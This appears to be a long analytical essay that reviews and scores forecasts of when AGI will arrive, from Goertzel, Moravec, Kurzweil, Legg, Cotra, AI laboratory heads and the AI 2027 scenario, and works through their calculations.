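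Goertzel's birthday remark was a joke and should not count as a failed forecast. The forecast to score is "less than ten years", which he made the same week and which has twenty months left. By Huang's and Brockman's reckoning, it has already come true.

### How the argument goes

Goertzel's reasoning has changed much less than his dates. He starts from the observation that a mind has several kinds of memory. In the 2009 talk he listed procedural memory (how to ride a bicycle), episodic memory (what happened at breakfast), declarative memory (that Paris is in France), sensory memory, and memory for what one is attending to and trying to do. He thinks different kinds of knowledge need different methods of learning and reasoning, and that general intelligence appears when all these methods work on one shared store of knowledge. He calls this effect "cognitive synergy".

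OpenCog was an attempt to build this. Its components share a network of nodes and links that can represent anything from a word to a plan. A logic engine derives new links from old ones and gives each a degree of certainty. An evolutionary learner generates small programs, keeps those that do a job best, and varies them to produce new ones. Another component gives every item in the network an importance value, which rises when the system uses the item and gradually falls when it doesn't.

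A household robot asked to "bring me the thing I was reading last night" would need a record of last night, the knowledge that people read books and tablets but not cushions, and a practised way of picking things up. A logic engine alone could draw millions of useless conclusions from what it knows about the house. The importance scores would direct it to the few facts that matter now, and if it still got stuck, the evolutionary learner could propose a rule for it to check. Goertzel is betting that each method can help the others like this when their searches would otherwise grow out of control.

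Goertzel also argues that the parts already exist. "I don't think we need fundamentally new algorithms," he said in Prague in 2018. He thought the field needed to connect its algorithms differently. In 2026 he told Shapira that the necessary ideas were already there in the history of AI and still had to be integrated. If that is true, the remaining work is mostly engineering, which goes faster with more people and money. He closed his 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

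Goertzel later added large language models to his argument, describing them as "an amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into the main loop of a thinking system without being its centre. He thinks they are bad at connecting their output to observed reality, at several kinds of memory, and at creativity. He thinks nobody in industry is trying to fix the lack of creativity, because "you don't need much creativity to make money". He also objects to how they learn. When a neural network trains on new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Companies therefore train a model, freeze it and sell the frozen version, whereas a brain keeps learning while it works.

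Goertzel proposes to put all this together in Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. It combines language models and other neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, runs across many computers, and has its own programming language, MeTTa.

Goertzel expects significantly superhuman AI within six to twelve months of human-level AGI. A system that can do science and engineering could rewrite its own software and use its hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently, and adjustments to chip factories might bring a similar gain a year or two later. He thinks the main constraint would be the system's own caution about modifying itself. Kurzweil, whose date for AGI he shares, allowed sixteen years for the same transition.

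In a 2024 speech, Goertzel offered "three lines of converging evidence" for his dates: Kurzweil's projection of AGI in 2029, the recent improvement in language models, and his own work on Hyperon. Kurzweil's date comes mainly from the growth of computing power and doesn't depend on any particular AI design. Goertzel says language models won't reach AGI alone, so only Hyperon is evidence for his particular route. The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a post on a sceptics' blog, rated Hyperon the best of the three arguments but still saw a huge leap from there to AGI in a few years. Goertzel granted in the speech that he "could be wrong", and that AGI might need something like a quantum computer with a million qubits.

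### If nobody really tries

When Shapira suggested that people hadn't tried hard enough to make the ten-year forecast come true, Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." This is a legitimate defence, but it leaves the original claim with little content.

A forecast that is conditional on effort gives the chance of AGI *if* the effort happens. To get a forecast about the actual world, one also needs the chance of the effort, and the chance of AGI without it:

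P(AGI) = P(AGI if effort) × P(effort) + P(AGI if no effort) × P(no effort)

Suppose that in 2006 someone gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2016 with an enormous effort and a 5% chance without one, and thought there was a 10% chance that the effort would happen. The overall chance of AGI by 2016 would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125. That person could honestly give a talk called "AGI in ten years if we really try" while being 87.5% sure that it wouldn't arrive by then. If nobody made the effort, what happened by 2016 would be evidence about only the 5% estimate, and the 80% estimate would remain untested.

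Goertzel says he agreed with Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 when it came out in 2005. If so, 2029 was his forecast for the world as it was, 2016 was his forecast for a world that cared about AGI, and he thought a serious effort would bring AGI about thirteen years sooner. He was recalling this twenty years later, but it would explain the two dates. Most of the people at AGI-09, by contrast, thought that even $100 billion a year would move their dates by only a few years.

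Another weakness of "really, really try" is that it doesn't specify how much effort is needed, so a forecaster can explain any failure by saying that people didn't try hard enough. Goertzel has at least now said when he thinks the effort began. He told Shapira that those who controlled the resources weren't willing to start until ChatGPT shocked them into it, and that "now our species is really trying". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so his ten years would end in November 2032, which is also the late end of his current range. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2033, he will no longer be able to blame a lack of effort.

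AGI in 2030 would do little to show that AGI had been possible in 2016, because the people trying now have far better computers. Goertzel accepts Kurzweil's view that AGI becomes feasible roughly as computing power approaches that of the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that willpower could have produced it more than a decade sooner. His answer to Shapira is that a real push in 1995 would have produced much better chips too. He may be right, but chipmakers in 1995 were already competing hard to make better chips for paying customers, and it isn't obvious how much a desire for AGI would have added.

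### OpenCog's deadlines

Goertzel's forecast for his own project, OpenCog, is easier to check than his forecast for humanity as a whole. OpenCog's roadmap set 2021 as the latest date for human-level AGI, which didn't arrive. *From here to AGI*, which Goertzel wrote with Yu, proposed another roadmap, which would develop early applications in several areas at once, including video games. It described the existing AGI architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

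Goertzel can fairly say that OpenCog's missed dates don't refute cognitive synergy, because nobody has finished building the design. But they don't support it either, and a date for AGI based on the design needs some evidence that the design works. By 2020 he had moved his hopes to a new version, Hyperon, and given it five to seven years. In 2024 its programming language was still "forthcoming", according to Live Science. In January 2026 he listed Hyperon among several approaches that people were "actively" pursuing, next to Yann LeCun's work on systems that learn a model of the physical world. He could describe the architecture but had no result on which it beat the language models.

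The five-to-seven-year estimate runs out in July 2027. It is conditional on "reasonable funding", with no figure given, so if Hyperon falls short, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it had too little money or the idea was wrong. A roadmap with a cost for each stage would have made this possible. Goertzel seems as confident as before. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research if he could, he said yes, partly because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway", meaning the large technology companies and the Chinese government.

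### The success of large neural networks

In 2020 Goertzel thought Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends", Mind Matters reported. Within four years he was citing progress in language models as a reason to expect AGI soon, though he still did not think they would be enough. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in the autumn of 2024, he called it "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI" in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*.

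Even if language models aren't the road to AGI, Goertzel's position suggests three ways their progress could bring it nearer. The models can serve as a component of an AGI system, they brought in the money he had wanted since 2006, and they let researchers work faster, as Astra does for him. None of these requires language models to be intelligent in his sense. But the component and the money support his date only if somebody builds the rest of the system, and most of the money has gone to companies that put the language model at the centre.

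He argues that these companies are quietly adopting his view. They now give their models external memories, code interpreters and programs that check mathematical proofs. When about 600,000 lines of the software behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code leaked, he saw in it "neural-symbolic hackery", meaning a neural network surrounded by conventional rule-based code. Shapira asked whether the last decade had instead supported the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Goertzel said that everyone sensible already knew scale was necessary, but he denies that it is enough. He points out that Sutton's learning systems still suffer from catastrophic forgetting when they run on bigger machines.

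The leaked code shows that a useful product needs more than a trained network, but not that the extra code supplies the missing intelligence. A language model that calls a calculator is very different from a shared store of knowledge in which logic and evolutionary algorithms are used for much of the thinking. Goertzel concedes that adding tools to a language model "doesn't go far enough". So the companies' practice supports the general claim that AGI will combine several methods, which nearly everyone at AGI-09 also accepted, but gives little support to Hyperon's way of combining them.

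His January column contains a forecast that bears on this. He expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems during 2026, "possibly including progress" on the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In September OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated it, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it, as the AGI Society recounts. This is the best result in his record, since he had forecast only progress on such problems and a formalised proof followed within eight months. (Several other predictions in the column, such as art that surprises its creators and "substantial steps forward" in household robots, are too vague to mark.)

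A proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's remark to Shapira that language models "in a shallow way recombine what was fed into them". He could reply that mathematics is the field in which a proof checker can provide the grounding that a language model lacks, so success there needn't carry over to fields where nothing checks the answers. Much of the wider dispute about current methods is over whether it does.

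Goertzel's date does not depend on his being right in that dispute. He told Shapira that AGI might come from scaling up language models or from integrating many mechanisms, and that either would fit Kurzweil's scheme. His 2029 forecast therefore depends much less on OpenCog and Hyperon, and much more on the curves of computing power that Kurzweil drew in 2005, than his decades of work on the two systems would suggest.

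## Dates calculated from the growth of computing power

Kurzweil's curves are part of an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec had been making since the 1970s. Human-level intelligence needs a certain amount of computation, and the brain gives a rough idea of how much. The price of computation falls at a measurable rate. Once enough computation is cheap, researchers will find methods that use it, because they can test more ideas and use less efficient ones. If all of this holds, forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive without knowing how it will work.

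Suppose a brain does the equivalent of B operations a second, an affordable computer does A, and the affordable figure doubles every D years. Then:

years until the hardware is affordable = D × log₂(B/A)

The logarithm makes the answer fairly insensitive to B. If the true figure for the brain is 100 times higher than the estimate, computers need fewer than seven extra doublings, which take about ten years at 18 months each. An error in D matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The formula also leaves out the time researchers need to find the methods.

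### Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting from the retina, one of the best understood pieces of nervous tissue. About ten times a second, the retina signals whether each of a million patches of the image contains an edge or movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

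Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which it did not evolve to play. This is a weak check because he had no independent reason to choose one-thirtieth.

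Moravec found that the computing capacity available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An individual AI program could use roughly 500 MIPS in 1998, so it needed 200,000 times more, or 17.6 doublings. These would take until about 2016 at the fastest of the three rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest. He expected a sufficiently powerful machine to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

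This is his date for the hardware only, though people often quote it as his date for human-level AI. He expected computers to need about another half-century to match people at what they do best, such as moving around and dealing with each other. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec likewise wrote that robots with brains of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He reckoned that $2,000 of specialised neural-network chips could do 2 billion such calculations a second in 1997, and that this would double every year. Twenty-three doublings give about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 2020. He expected a machine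 to pass the Turing test in 2029, which left nine years to develop the software. He thought much of it would come from studying how the brain works.

The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, but both expected matching hardware to become affordable in roughly the same decade. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both extrapolated from much the same trend in computing prices.

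Moravec's own hardware dates had moved a long way by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | What would provide them | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
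| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's early dates assumed a huge effort, as Goertzel's later did, and he dropped them when he saw that nobody was going to make that effort. After the mid-1980s his date hardly moved, even though he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the assumed price of the machine to a tenth. The cost of computing had started to fall faster, which offset both changes.

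### Shane Legg's 2028

Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 and has given almost the same date for AGI ever since. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post of 7 December 2009, Legg (2009) wrote that he had spent the previous ten years predicting "roughly human level AGI" for 2025. In a more exact forecast, he still gave 2025 as the most likely year, with a mean of 2028, and was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

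He thought the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". Progress would depend on whether anyone found the right algorithms. Findings from neuroscience gave him some reason for optimism, because the brain seemed to learn from reward in much the same way as some existing machine-learning programs, which suggested that those programs were on the right track. He was less sure about the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of our perceiving and planning. He thought neuroscientists might not explain it soon, but guessed that within ten years deep neural networks or something similar would be able to do what the cortex does.

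In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident of an 18-year window when other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked had roughly similar estimates. He admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". He also thought Tenenbaum's field had little to offer AGI. Legg's reply explains his view better than it explains his 90% confidence in it.

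At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The most likely year then comes first, the 50% year next and the average last. For such a curve, if s measures its spread:

average wait ÷ most likely wait = e^(1.5s²)

The waits, counted from the start of 2012 to the middle of each year, are 16.5 and 13.5 years, so s is about 0.37 and the 50% year is 2027. But his numbers didn't all come from this curve, which gives a 90% chance by about 2036 or 2037, while his 90% year in Alexander Kruel's interview series that year was 2050. His 10% and 50% years there were 2018 and 2028.

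On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He evidently meant by the end of that year, because he added that someone was sure to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he was "still 50-50 by 2028", but specified that he meant minimal AGI, which he sets at typical human cognitive ability. He said full AGI would take three to six years more.

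One way to see how much his view has changed is to take the 2011 curve and update it only on the fact that AGI had not yet arrived:

| Date | What Legg said | What the 2011 curve gives |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by the end of 2028 | About 50% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, for minimal AGI | About 35% |

His 2023 forecast was what it would have been if he had learned nothing in twelve years except that AGI had not yet arrived. He kept the same number in December 2025, which meant he had become more optimistic, because a little over two more years had passed without AGI.

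He has kept the same date for 16 years, while most of the field expected AGI later than he did. At least one well-known forecaster, then, has not kept pushing AGI further away. His consistency doesn't show that he is right, because nothing has happened yet that would settle the question.

Other parts of his forecast have changed more than the date. If he left equal chances on either side of his 2009 window, he gave only 5% to dates after 2036. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* reports that in 2023 he gave an 80% chance before 2037, which leaves about 20% for later dates. The milestone may have changed too. His date has held if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but has slipped to between 2031 and 2034 if the phrase meant full AGI.

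Legg also explains the forecast differently now. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially, which would make it valuable to find algorithms that could use more of both. He said he had expected researchers to start training models during the 2020s on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. This is a good description of how large language models came about. He may well have believed it in 2009, but his post from that year doesn't mention the growth of data, and the reasoning he wrote down then was about neuroscience.

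### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000. He knew that supercomputers would reach that power much sooner, but asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available. In the same paper, he predicted that big computers at a factory would do the learning and that the results would then be copied into huge numbers of robots. This answers his question, because a company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to spend far more than $20 million on the original.

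In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model around this one-off cost. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the foundation wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive because it was deciding how to spend its money. Cotra's milestone was "transformative AI", which she pictured as a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research.

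Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Because nobody knew, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was all the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. Others assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and varied the length of the task it had to learn from. Predicting the next word takes a reader about a second, so each attempt uses little computation. If the result of a plan is only known after a week, each attempt uses far more. She gave every anchor a weight and combined them into one very wide probability distribution.

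She then forecast how much computation the largest project could afford each year, based on hardware prices, how much people would spend and progress in algorithms. Better algorithms count as extra computation because they reduce the amount needed for the same result. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the largest project can afford the required computation by then.

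A simplified run shows how the pieces fit together. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that is $1 million. Her median requirement was 10³⁵, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, so the gap is a factor of 10¹². She had the price of hardware halving every 2.5 years, which gives 1.32 times as much computation per dollar each year. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year and spending grows by a factor of 2.1:

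1.32 × 1.3 × 2.1 ≈ 3.6 times more effective computation each year

log(10¹²) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years, which is late 2041

But by then the training run would cost about $9 trillion. If spending instead stops growing when it reaches $100 billion in 2035, the remaining gap is a factor of about 2,300. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone shrink it by a factor of 1.32 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7 a year, so closing it takes another 14 years and the date becomes 2050.

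That happens to match Cotra's published median of about 2050, though the $100 billion limit is an arbitrary choice, and a limit of $1 trillion would give 2046. The table repeats the run with other requirements and with much faster algorithmic progress:

| Computation required | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁵ | 2050 | 2033 |
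| 10³⁷ | 2058 | 2035 |

For someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that 10³³ operations are enough, a 50% chance that 10³⁵ are and a 75% chance that 10³⁷ are, the middle column implies a 25% chance by 2041, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2058. Cotra's full model also included about a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would not work with any remotely affordable amount of computation.

### How her dates moved

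In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised that to 35%, moved her median to 2040, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. By 2023 her median was 2036, according to AISafety.info, which put it 13 years away, compared with 30 years in 2020.

Much of the 2022 change came from Cotra setting a less demanding threshold. She had pictured AI that could automate science in general, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also need a smaller model than automating all of them. She also decided that such a model did not need to learn new skills quickly, so it could be trained mostly on short tasks that took little computing power.

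Her other reasons included new evidence that deep learning had kept improving with scale and, on several benchmarks, had improved faster than forecasters expected. She also found that her starting price for hardware was wrong by a factor of nearly ten, because of three separate errors in the same direction.

Cotra's new probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. She explains that if AI hasn't arrived fairly soon, the models that made her expect it are probably wrong, and she would go back to a much vaguer view. She also acknowledges pressures on her judgment in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which was a reason to move too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early.

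Cotra's biggest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later measurements, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. She was close on hardware prices and spending, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres of the 2020s. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 her assumptions implied.

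Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 1.7 a year. She then lowered the figure because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, while nobody could aim directly at transformative AI. This adjustment was reasonable, but in the simplified run, using 1.7 would have given 2040, ten years earlier than her lower figure did.

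### What the calculations leave out

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought from the start that computing power was the wrong thing to measure. He believed that the machines of the early 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was short of ideas, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the chance to find out. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he estimated was roughly that of an insect, because funding shrank and more groups shared it. Programs improved once they had more power. A program with 1 MIPS could track a white line, one with 10 could follow a patch of grey, and one with 100 could follow a road. Programmers had to tell a text-reading program with 10 MIPS what the parts of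 letters look like, but one with 100 could learn them from examples.

This is decent evidence that hardware held AI back, but not that human-level AI arrives soon after the hardware is good enough. In the mid-1980s, Moravec estimated that 10¹³ operations a second would match a brain and that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. Legg noted in 2009 that a PC with two good graphics cards already did about that many, at least on the matrix arithmetic that suits them best. The hardware had come a decade early, but nobody knew how to make a mind with it. Moravec could answer that he had since raised his figure to 10¹⁴, but the forecast then depends largely on the delay between having the hardware and finding the methods, which nobody has a good way to calculate. He allowed about two decades for it, and Kurzweil allowed nine years.

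The success of language models has made the link between hardware and methods look much stronger. In a 2024 interview, the writer Gwern treated GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil were right, because it showed that a fairly simple method keeps improving with more computation. Legg had argued in 2009 that faster computers make it easier to find algorithms and also let a clumsy algorithm succeed. So McCarthy was probably wrong that the hardware of 1970 was enough, although people still had to invent the methods.

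Critics have also objected to using the brain as a yardstick at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, distrusted Cotra's anchors and expected some new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Engineers who didn't know how to build a wing couldn't have predicted the aeroplane by extending a curve of engine power. Cotra herself could not get short-term predictions from the comparison. She asked how good a mouse would be at coding "if it'd been bred over millennia to write code", a question nobody can answer.

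Astral Codex Ten replies that no such upheaval has occurred so far. It adds that the strangest anchors hardly mattered because the very high and very low ones cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. The simplified run partly supports this. A requirement 100 times higher delays the date by only two years when algorithms improve quickly, but by eight or nine years when they improve slowly and spending has stopped growing. The choice of anchor therefore matters most when AGI is far off.

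The uncertain inputs are a bigger problem. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long calculation depended on one or two guesses. He mainly blamed the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, which turned out to matter little, but he also pointed out how thin the evidence on algorithms was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for how fast hardware and algorithms improve. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now favour. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further, arguing that making such an estimate privately has some value but that publishing one that needs so many caveats is a mistake.

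That seems too strict, because Cotra published her inputs, which let others find the wrong one and replace it. When Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. *Takeoff Speeds Update* makes a similar correction, with effective computation growing by a factor of about 12 a year instead of the roughly 2.5 it attributes to the original. The two analyses give different figures for the old assumption, but both find it far too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, models of this kind now give central estimates in the 2030s.

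The corrected dates may still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's forecast of the 2050s to be about twenty years too late by comparing it with what informed people expect today, and those expectations can't be checked until AGI arrives. The measured inputs are past growth rates, and spending in particular can't keep multiplying for long, as the $9 trillion training run shows.

The later version that Crox corrected was Tom Davidson's, from 2023. Unlike Moravec's price curves and Cotra's original model, it included AI that speeds up its own development by doing some of the research. This change alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

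## Dates that rest on AI doing AI research: laboratory heads and AI 2027

Many of the forecasts that give the earliest dates for AGI now rely on the feedback that Davidson added to his model. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they speed up research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. The date of AGI then depends mostly on when a company automates its own research.

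The argument has five premises:

- AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research: the programming, then choosing experiments and working out what the results mean.
- Better methods account for a large part of AI progress. If progress came only from buying more chips, automating the researchers would change little.
- Extra research labour speeds up progress even when a company has no more chips for experiments.
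- The speed-up outruns diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more work.
- AI that excels at AI research can soon master the rest of human intellectual work, or build systems that can.

The premise about better methods has the most support. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits algorithms with about half of all AI scaling since 2020. How much extra labour helps is harder to judge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a simple case in which labour and computing power matter equally:

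pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the number of chips keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of AI progress. Because the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. On these assumptions, a laboratory whose researchers all worked ten times as fast would advance only twice as fast.

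### What the laboratory heads have predicted

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, but they didn't mean the same thing by it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline now only months away. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restated the prediction precisely enough to be proved wrong and gave it about a 6% chance of coming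 true. It also called it unfortunate that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions that people could check.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the next presidential term, which ends in January 2029. His rough test was whether an AI could do what very skilled people in important jobs do. Later that year he announced two internal goals, an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might miss them. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the intern goal, which it had both set and assessed itself, and it kept the 2028 date. That date is a target, so it doesn't show how likely Altman thinks success is. It is also a date for automated research, and AGI would follow soon afterwards only if the rest of the argument holds.

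Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has the most demanding definition. Like the DeepMind Institute, he requires AGI to cover the full range of human abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In March 2025 CNBC reported his estimate as five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He had shortened his estimate by three to seven years in only 19 months.

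### How AI 2027 reached its dates

These predictions came with little published reasoning. The most detailed public version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027.

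The calculation begins with a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, thirty times as fast. It must also be cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget pays for thirty copies per human engineer. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when such a system would arrive.

One extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes and seemed to be doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record in tournaments, thought it would need ten years. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, Lifland's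 figure requires:

log₂(20,000 hours ÷ 15 minutes) ≈ 16.3 doublings

At 4.5 months each, these doublings take 73 months, until the spring of 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months, until the spring of 2028. Lifland gave each pattern a 45% chance. The full model also included AI speeding up research along the way. With Lifland's middle values, this brought both dates forward by more than a year, to September 2028 for steady doubling times and January 2027 for shrinking ones.

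The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. A curve fitted to past scores projected that AI would match the best people in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed abilities such a system would still lack, including handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. They estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's middle estimates add up to about 42 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to 75.

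After allowing for everything the models left out, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three FutureSearch forecasters had a combined median of 2033.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start by assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027. They estimate how long the remaining stages would take people working without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips, then divide that time by a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of such work that gets done in one week with AI's help. They guess that a superhuman coder makes programming about 100 times faster, but they give it a multiplier of only 5 because researchers still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

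If the multiplier grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ over a stage that would take people h years, then:

calendar years = h × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

| Next milestone | Years for people alone | Multiplier, start to end | Calculated time | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human one but faster | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human one | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
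| Superintelligence, vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | December 2027 |

The calculation fits 118 years of human research into about ten months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take almost 24 years, so the ten-month figure depends almost entirely on the acceleration continuing. The inputs are also extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which includes this uncertainty, has a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence and an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

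### The most likely year and the medians

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but its authors' medians were later, as in Legg's lopsided forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing and that the others' medians were later. It suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

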